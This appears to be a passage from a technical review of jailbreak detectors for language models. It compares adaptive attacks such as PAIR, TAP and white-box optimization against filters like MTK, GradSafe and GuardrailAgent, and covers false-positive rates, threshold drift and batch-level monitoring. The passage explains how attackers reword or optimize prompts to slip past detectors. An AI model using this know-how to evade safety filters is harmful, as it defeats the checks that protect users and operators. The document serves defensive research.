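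PAIR and a similar method called TAP use a language model to revise a prompt in response to the protected model's answers, so the rewording aims to make the attack work rather than to avoid the filter. Across three protected models, GuardrailAgent caught 70.0% to 76.9% of PAIR attacks and 78.1% to 90.6% of TAP attacks, even though it also checks the protected model's answers. It caught every attack from AIM and AutoDAN, which rely on recurring role-play patterns. Free rewriting therefore seems to help attackers more than the synonym test suggests.

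### An attacker who knows everything

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* considers a much stronger attacker, who knows all the details of both the detector and the protected model. The researchers used an optimization program to change a jailbreak so that it would both produce a harmful answer and look harmless to the detector. They tested four existing detectors and their own, MTK, which ranks stored prompts by distance at every layer of the protected model. They aimed for each detector to block about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts:

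| Detector | What it uses | Ordinary GCG attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks caught, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks caught, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to a direction linked to refusals | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | A learned safe region for the model's internal states | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | Gradients, which measure how the model's parameters affect its output | 71% | 12% | 0% |
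| HSF | A classifier that reads the last layer | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| MTK | Ranks of the nearest harmless examples at every layer | 95% | 76% | 85% |

The researchers argue that the first four failed because each applies a fixed rule to a fixed representation of the prompt. An attacker who knows the rule can search for harmful prompts that it classifies as harmless, and a representation with thousands of dimensions gives the attacker many directions to try. If the detector reads only some of the layers, the harmful content can also remain in the layers it doesn't read. By their argument, any detector that separates harmful from harmless prompts in a fixed space has this problem, including one that measures distance to known examples.

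MTK is harder to optimize against because a small change to a prompt often leaves its ranks unchanged, which gives the program little guidance. The attacker has to optimize a related measure instead, such as how close the prompt is to the harmless examples and how far it is from the malicious ones. MTK stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts but no jailbreaks. Against ten kinds of ordinary jailbreak, its average ROC-AUC was between 0.923 and 0.953 on four models.

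Moving an attack towards the harmless examples can make it harder to detect but also less likely to work. In one series of tests, the researchers pulled the attacks' internal states towards these examples and gradually gave this aim more weight. At the lowest weight, 62% of attacks worked and MTK caught 80% of them. At the highest weight, MTK caught only 29%, but just 21% of the attacks still worked. The estimated share that both worked and escaped detection rose only from 12% to 15%. When the researchers instead pulled each attack towards its single nearest harmless example, most attacks stopped working once this aim had substantial weight.

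So moving a prompt away from known attacks can make it less likely to work. The estimates of combined success may be inaccurate, though, because the researchers multiplied the share of attacks that worked by the share that escaped detection. This assumes that the attacks MTK misses are as likely to work as the ones it catches.

The study tested four detectors that read the protected model's internals, and the attacker had complete access to them, so it doesn't prove that every fixed distance space fails. A filter with a separate, secret encoder would be harder to optimize against, although many filters use public encoders that an attacker can download. MTK also measures distances in fixed spaces, one for each layer, before it turns those distances into ranks.

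MTK's robustness is also less certain than that of a detector that has withstood independent attacks, because MTK's designers also designed the adaptive attacks used to test it. Such attacks have broken many published defenses, and an attacker may find a better way to manipulate the ranks than the three the designers tried. Even in their test, MTK missed 24% of the adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 15% of those on Vicuna.

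### Training on paraphrases

A developer can try to reduce how far rewording moves a prompt by using paraphrases of the same prompt as positives in a triplet or contrastive loss. For instance, a certain rewording might move the attack in the first example by 0.30 before training but only 0.15 afterward. If the reference stays 0.30 away, that rewording no longer moves the attack out of the blocked region.

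Training a filter on paraphrases might keep reworded prompts near the known examples. The most relevant evidence is Pham and colleagues' contrastive loss, which brought versions of the same case closer together. But those versions differed mainly in format, and nobody was searching for one that would evade detection. A filter trained on one language model's paraphrases might also learn that model's style of rewording and fail when a person rewords the prompt.

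The training data should also include harmless look-alikes, as Latent Guard's did, or the encoder may learn to ignore the one word that makes a request harmless. A useful test would therefore use prompts kept out of training to compare how far paraphrases and harmless counterparts move from the original prompts, and to measure how many attacks still work after adaptive rewording.

### Storing more varied examples

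More varied references can leave attackers fewer ways to reword a prompt and avoid detection, as the second reference did in the geometric example. Alanova and colleagues tested parts of their collection and found that the benefit depends on the attacks. For attacks in familiar formats, translated into Russian by M2M100, increasing the collection from a quarter of its full size to three quarters raised detection from 61.1% to 74.5%, while the false-positive rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.6%.

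The same approach had a worse tradeoff on Aegis 2.0. Increasing the collection from a quarter to its full size raised detection of English attacks from 16.9% to 28.8%, but it also raised the false-positive rate from 5.5% to 11.8%. These experiments varied the number of references, but a developer might do better by choosing references for their variety. MTK's results also suggest that size alone isn't enough. Its average ROC-AUC on three attacks rose from 0.838 with 200 references per class to 0.938 with 800, then fell to 0.906 with 1,600.

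Chang and colleagues tested whether GuardrailAgent could build up its own references from attacks that its answer check caught. It started with no references and used no outside sources. After about 90 attacks, the share of attacks it caught before the model answered had risen from 3.3% to 80.0%. It detected nearly 100% of attacks based on fixed templates after a few examples, but worked much less well against PAIR and TAP.

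### Comparing intent

A filter could also summarize a prompt's purpose and compare the summary instead of the original wording. Researchers proposed an "essence-driven" defense of this kind in 2025. Two attacks with the same intent but different wording should then be close together, if the summaries capture that intent. If a harmless frame misleads the model that writes the summary, the comparison will be based on the wrong intent.

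GuardrailAgent's second check is related because it compares a prompt with summaries of attack techniques. It caught 79% of the reworded prompts that had escaped the stored examples. This is the best evidence here for the approach, although some of those prompts may no longer have worked as attacks. Chang and colleagues also found that, for PAIR and TAP, comparing prompts with stored jailbreaks was more informative than comparing them with the summaries. Summaries of known techniques may therefore help least when attackers rewrite prompts most freely, although a summary of each prompt's own intent could behave differently.

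Using a language model to interpret prompts also gives attackers another target. Chang and colleagues added five kinds of instruction to jailbreaks to try to confuse GuardrailAgent. In the worst case, its prompt checks caught 85.9% of the jailbreaks, down from 93.1%. They attribute the drop to the added text distorting the original prompts rather than to the model following the instructions, but they don't report how many of the altered jailbreaks still worked. The prompt checks also took 6.8 seconds on average, compared with about 0.05 seconds per prompt for Reflex-Guard's fastest version.

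### Checking the answer

Checking the model's answer as well as the prompt can catch an attack regardless of how the prompt was worded. Chang and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B. GuardrailAgent's prompt checks caught 86.3% of them, and its answer check caught 15.9% of the rest, raising overall detection only to 88.5%.

One possible reason for the small gain is that GuardrailAgent looks for answers similar to the ones it has stored, so it can miss an unusual harmful answer just as it can miss an unusual prompt. But Llama Guard 4, which uses a trained model instead of stored answers, did no better. Its prompt check missed 40.8% of the jailbreaks, and its answer check caught 13.7% of the missed ones.

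AutoDefense, which has several language models examine each answer, caught 47.3% of the harmful answers. It examined all of them, not just those from attacks that another filter had missed. To measure how much AutoDefense would add to a distance filter, researchers would have to test it on the answers to reworded prompts that had passed that filter.

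## How many ordinary prompts are blocked, and does the threshold hold over time?

Every check an operator adds, on prompts or answers, also blocks some harmless messages. If almost all messages are harmless, a check with a false-positive rate of only 1% can block far more of them than there are attacks.

### When attacks are rare

Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful prompts and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, it blocks 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of blocked prompts that are harmful, is therefore 95 out of 1,094, or about 9%.

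Catching more attacks hardly helps. A filter that caught all 100 would still be right in only 9.1% of its blocks. Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more:

| Harmless prompts blocked | Number blocked out of 99,900 | Attacks blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 95 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

*PIDS-Bench* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to two trained detectors of prompt injections. If 10% of inputs were attacks, 89% of one detector's alarms and 81% of the other's would be correct. If only 1 in 1,000 inputs were an attack, those figures would fall to 7.0% and 3.8% at the same thresholds.

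Low precision is easier to accept if a block only sends the prompt to a slower, more careful check. In the first example, that check would examine about 1% of all prompts. If blocked prompts get no answer at all, ten harmless users are refused for every attack stopped.

### Why ROC-AUC hides the problem

ROC-AUC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0% to 100%. Many operators would want a false-positive rate below 1%, but that range makes up only a hundredth of the average. A detector could catch no attacks until it blocks 1% of harmless prompts, then catch every attack beyond that point. Its ROC-AUC would be 0.99, but it would be useless to an operator who can't block more than 1% of harmless prompts.

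Fixing the false-positive rate and reporting how many attacks the detector catches is more informative. The result can still make a detector look better than it would be in use, because an operator has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which studies detectors that look for injected instructions in the output of software tools, sets its threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on the same harmless examples it uses for testing, and acknowledges that this favors the detectors.

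### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens when the harmless prompts used to set the threshold differ from the ones users send. They tested four detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe trained on MTK's stored prompts) on attacks from twelve jailbreak families. All four detectors read a language model's internal states, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a filter with a separate encoder.

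The researchers first set each threshold so that it would block 5% of harmless prompts, judging by 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then tried these thresholds on 500 harmless prompts from real users, taken from ToxicChat. Finally, they set new thresholds using about 1,000 other ToxicChat prompts. These are the results when Llama 2 was the protected model, with detection averaged over the twelve families:

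| Detector | ROC-AUC | ToxicChat prompts blocked, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, 5% ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught, 1% ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.935 | 23.6% | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 7.8% | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.8% | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |

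With the Dolly threshold, MTK caught nearly every attack but blocked almost a quarter of the real users' harmless prompts. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the false-positive rate back to about 5%, but MTK missed 43% of the attacks. At a 1% false-positive rate, it missed seven eighths of them. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, only about 0.7% to 2.9% of the prompts blocked by each of the four detectors would be attacks at the strictest threshold.

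The other three models gave similar results. The best average detection rate at the 1% setting was 41.6%, for the linear probe on Llama 3. MTK had the highest ROC-AUC on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks.

With a sample of only 200 prompts, chance alone could raise a 5% rate to about 9%. But MTK blocked fewer harmless prompts when the researchers set its threshold on 200 ToxicChat prompts than when they set it on Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. Thresholds also transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat, the other collection of real conversations, than from Dolly to either.

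The detectors missed almost all attacks from some families, which the averages don't show. SAA attacks put the request in a template and add an optimized string of text. On Llama 2, MTK had a ROC-AUC of 0.942 against SAA but caught only 11.4% of these attacks at the 5% setting. Most of them scored just below the threshold. Lowering it enough to catch them all would have raised the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6%.

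An operator might respond by storing examples of the missed family. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA and setting the threshold again. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same references with ordinary harmful prompts did much less damage.

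So adding references can worsen detection of other harmful prompts, as well as cause false matches when the threshold stays fixed. However, MTK uses unusual patterns in the ranks of a prompt's neighbors, and a filter that just blocks prompts near a harmful reference may be less erratic.

The choice of references also affects how much to trust published results. MTK's released code draws its references with a fixed random seed for each model. When Tehabsim and colleagues compared 50 seeds, the released seed gave the best average ROC-AUC on three models and the second best on the fourth. They don't speculate about why. Another draw would probably do somewhat worse.

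Tehabsim and colleagues tested published jailbreaks but no adaptive attacks, so a determined attacker would probably evade these detectors more often. But they also had to adapt HiddenDetect and, for three of the models, GradSafe, which may have put those two detectors at a disadvantage.

### Blocking the same question in other words

A filter may let a harmless question through but block a paraphrase of it. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested this with 150 harmless prompts and five classifiers from five vendors: Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the harmless paraphrases.

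The 150 prompts came from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of harmless questions that sound dangerous, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic. A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which harmless prompts were tested, because easier prompts give much lower rates. On the 1,000 harmless prompts that Chang and colleagues used to test GuardrailAgent, Llama Guard 4 blocked 0.1% and OpenAI Moderation 2.2%. In *HE-Guardrail* (2026), a version of Llama Guard rejected 1.4% of general instructions and 2.2% of prompts from OR-Bench.

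Punjabi treats blocking a prompt as rejecting the hypothesis that it is harmless. A false positive means rejecting this hypothesis when it is true. In hypothesis testing, statisticians choose the threshold to limit how often this happens, but the default thresholds of these classifiers come with no such limit.

Punjabi proposes a permutation test, which compares a prompt's score with the scores of its paraphrases. In the standard form of such a test, the p-value is

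p = (1 + number of paraphrases that score at least as high) / (1 + number of paraphrases)

If there are nine paraphrases and the original scores higher than all of them, p is 1/10. If the ten texts are interchangeable, each is equally likely to get the highest score, so the original scores higher than all the others at most 10% of the time. An operator who blocks a prompt only when p is 0.1 or less will therefore block at most 10% of harmless prompts, however bad the classifier is.

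The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that swapping the original prompt with one of its paraphrases doesn't change the probabilities of the scores. This assumption could easily fail. For example, a language model asked to paraphrase "How do I kill a Python process?" might always replace "kill" with "terminate" or "stop". The original would then score highest far more often than one time in ten, and the filter would block it.

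Punjabi found that the p-values for the harmless prompts were far from evenly spread. If the texts were exchangeable, the p-values would be evenly spread for any classifier, apart from ties, so the exchangeability assumption may not have held well here.

Using a separate threshold for each prompt, based on its paraphrases, lowered the false-positive rate to 11–23%, but it also lowered detection on JailbreakBench from 36–100% to 10–42%. Four of the five classifiers caught only 10–14% of the jailbreaks, about the same as the share of harmless prompts they blocked, so they worked about as well as blocking prompts at random.

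One possible reason is that a jailbreak stands out from its own paraphrases only if rewording lowers its score. If the classifier scores all the versions as equally dangerous, the original gets an average rank and passes, so the test can limit false alarms and still filter jailbreaks poorly.

Developers can also train a classifier to score paraphrases alike. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that this training reduced the variation in scores across paraphrases by about 58% in six open safety classifiers and improved their accuracy on benchmarks by about 2.5% on average. But a consistent filter could still be wrong, for example by blocking every version of a harmless question.

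### Nine months of new jailbreaks

Even a threshold set on real prompts can become outdated as users and attackers change their habits. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) studied such changes using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from ten months of 2023. Its detector was a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained to classify prompts rather than compare them with stored examples. When the model was trained only on the first month's data, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

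They then retrained the detector every week on all the prompts so far. One version learned from the correct labels, and another from labels it had given each week's prompts itself. At a threshold that blocked 0.1% of harmless prompts, both versions caught 99.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 95.8% without retraining. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about half of the retrained detector's blocked prompts would be jailbreaks, a far higher share than in the first example.

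Self-labeling worked less well under other conditions. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a false-positive rate of 1%:

| Setup | No retraining | Weekly, own labels | Weekly, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial data | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial data | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One month, only the final classifier retrained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

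The last row is the closest to a distance filter, because the network that represents the prompts stayed the same. Training a new classifier on top of it was enough to keep up with the new jailbreaks when the labels were correct, but when the detector supplied its own labels, it did slightly worse than with no retraining. Piet and colleagues ran these variations only once, so a drop of less than a point may be chance, but self-labeling clearly lost the advantage it had in the first row.

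The drift in this dataset was also fairly gentle. Piet and colleagues simulated about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by inserting harmful requests into 76 templates from a website where users voted on jailbreaks. They sampled ten a day according to the templates' popularity and how fast it was growing, so the same templates keep recurring. Nearly all the harmless prompts came from WildChat and nearly all the jailbreaks from elsewhere, so the detector may have learned some differences between sources, as Fomin's probes could have. The attackers also didn't react to the detector.

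The retrained detector caught few attacks of a kind missing from the data. Among attacks that got a harmful answer, it caught 10% of those from AutoDAN and 14% of those from GCG. A detector that labels nearly all the new attacks harmless can't learn to catch them by retraining on its own labels.

Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system that looks for jailbreaks by what they do:

1. It checks whether the protected model's answer is harmful, and ignores the prompt if it isn't.
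2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The system puts ten other harmful requests into that text, each asking for a different kind of harm, and sends the results to a small model.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it treats the text as a jailbreak.

This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. On the main dataset, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that got a harmful answer and blocked 1% of harmless prompts. It works only after the model has answered, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find new jailbreaks, which analysts could examine and then add to the detector's training data.

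### What people still check

Ming and colleagues describe a self-updating filter at Sangfor that doesn't rely on its own labels in this way. People confirm each new threat before the system generates any training data. The researchers keep this step partly because it makes the system harder to poison with misleading prompts.

A security team collects new techniques from customers, internal attack exercises, recent papers and online forums, and writes a description to go with the 30 or more examples that start an update. Ming and colleagues think techniques vary too much for automatic detection to be reliable.

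Customers also discover most of the harmful subjects that the filter doesn't yet cover. A bank, for example, might notice that requests for gambling advice are getting through. The system also searches for such subjects by computing each conversation's average cosine distance to its ten nearest training examples. It keeps the conversations that lie farther away than 99% of the training examples lie from one another, groups them by similarity, and alerts the security team once a group has at least 30 members. The team then decides whether the group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change in what users ask about, or noise.

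This rule flags whatever is far from known examples. A filter that has only harmless references and blocks everything the rule flags will block too many ordinary prompts, but here the rule blocks nothing. Even if users' habits never changed, about 1% of conversations, or 10,000 in a million, would exceed the threshold, so the team needs the grouping step to keep its work manageable. But grouping can leave a new harm unnoticed until 30 similar conversations have arrived.

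The updates corrected two quite different problems. These are the results for two threats, on test sets drawn mostly from Sangfor's own traffic:

| Threat | Attacks caught, original filter | Attacks caught, updated | Harmless prompts blocked, original filter | Harmless prompts blocked, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling advice | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

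The original filter missed most gambling requests. It caught nearly all role-play jailbreaks, but only by also blocking two thirds of the harmless prompts in that test. A team that counted only missed attacks would not have noticed this overblocking.

The system marks an updated filter as ready to deploy if its F1 is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one, and there is also a release review. F1 depends on the mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the test, so this rule doesn't directly limit false alarms in real traffic. After six updates, F1 on six public benchmarks was between 0.2 points lower and 3 points higher than at the start, which suggests that the updates didn't harm the filter's general performance.

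Several of the researchers work at Sangfor, and they were evaluating the company's own product on threats they chose and test sets they built. They released the test sets, so others can check part of the evaluation. The system couldn't handle one of the 15 threats, an attack in a language with little training data, where the models that generate the examples are weak.

### Testing many prompts together

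Sangfor's search for groups of unfamiliar conversations uses information that no single prompt contains. Batch-level testing extends this by checking whether a whole collection of prompts differs from normal traffic.

Suppose 1% of harmless prompts score just below a filter's threshold. In a batch of 10,000 harmless prompts, 100 should fall in that range, give or take about 10. If an attacker adds 100 versions of a jailbreak that all score in that range, the filter lets each one through, but the count rises to about 200, which would almost never happen by chance.

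That test works because it checks the relevant scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is more general and compares all the scores. For every possible score, it compares the share of prompts at or below that score in the new batch with the share in a reference sample. The test result is the largest difference between the two shares. With a very large reference sample and a batch of n independent prompts, a difference above about 1.36/√n arises by chance 5% of the time.

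If attacks make up a share ε of the batch, they can change this difference by at most about ε. For the change to reach 1.36/√n, the batch needs about (1.36/ε)² prompts. That is about 185 prompts if 10% are attacks, 18,500 if 1% are, and 1.85 million if 0.1% are, even if every attack scores higher than every harmless prompt.

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) ran this kind of test continuously on the most recent 100 or 200 scores from four safety classifiers. The test correctly raised an alarm in 86.8% of 800 trials, and with the 100-score window it took about 40 prompts on average. However, the traffic in these trials changed from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, a far larger change than a few attacks among many ordinary prompts. On varied traffic like that of a real service, false alarms were 5.4 times as frequent unless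 Leong recalibrated the alarm threshold on representative traffic.

*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* tries to deal with dilution by comparing a language model's internal states for a batch of prompts with those for an attack-free reference sample, and searching for the features that differ most. The test therefore needs no examples of attacks, and the features it finds can help an analyst identify the suspicious prompts. On a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

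Batch testing can reveal a campaign made up of prompts that each look acceptable, as AdvGuard did for related queries in one session. It can't replace the check on each prompt, because it raises an alarm after some attacks have reached the model and won't detect a single harmful request in a large batch.

An alarm can also have a harmless cause, since exam season or a new group of customers can change the scores just as an attack can. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) points out that ordinary tests react to small differences that don't hurt a model's performance, and proposes testing instead whether the new data are substantially worse than the old. Someone still has to read some of the prompts to find out whether a filter needs a new threshold.

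Reading a random sample of prompts gives a much better estimate of false alarms than of missed attacks. If the filter blocked 10 of 1,000 randomly chosen harmless prompts, its false-positive rate would probably be between 0.5% and 1.8%. But if 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain only about one attack, far too few to estimate how many the filter misses.
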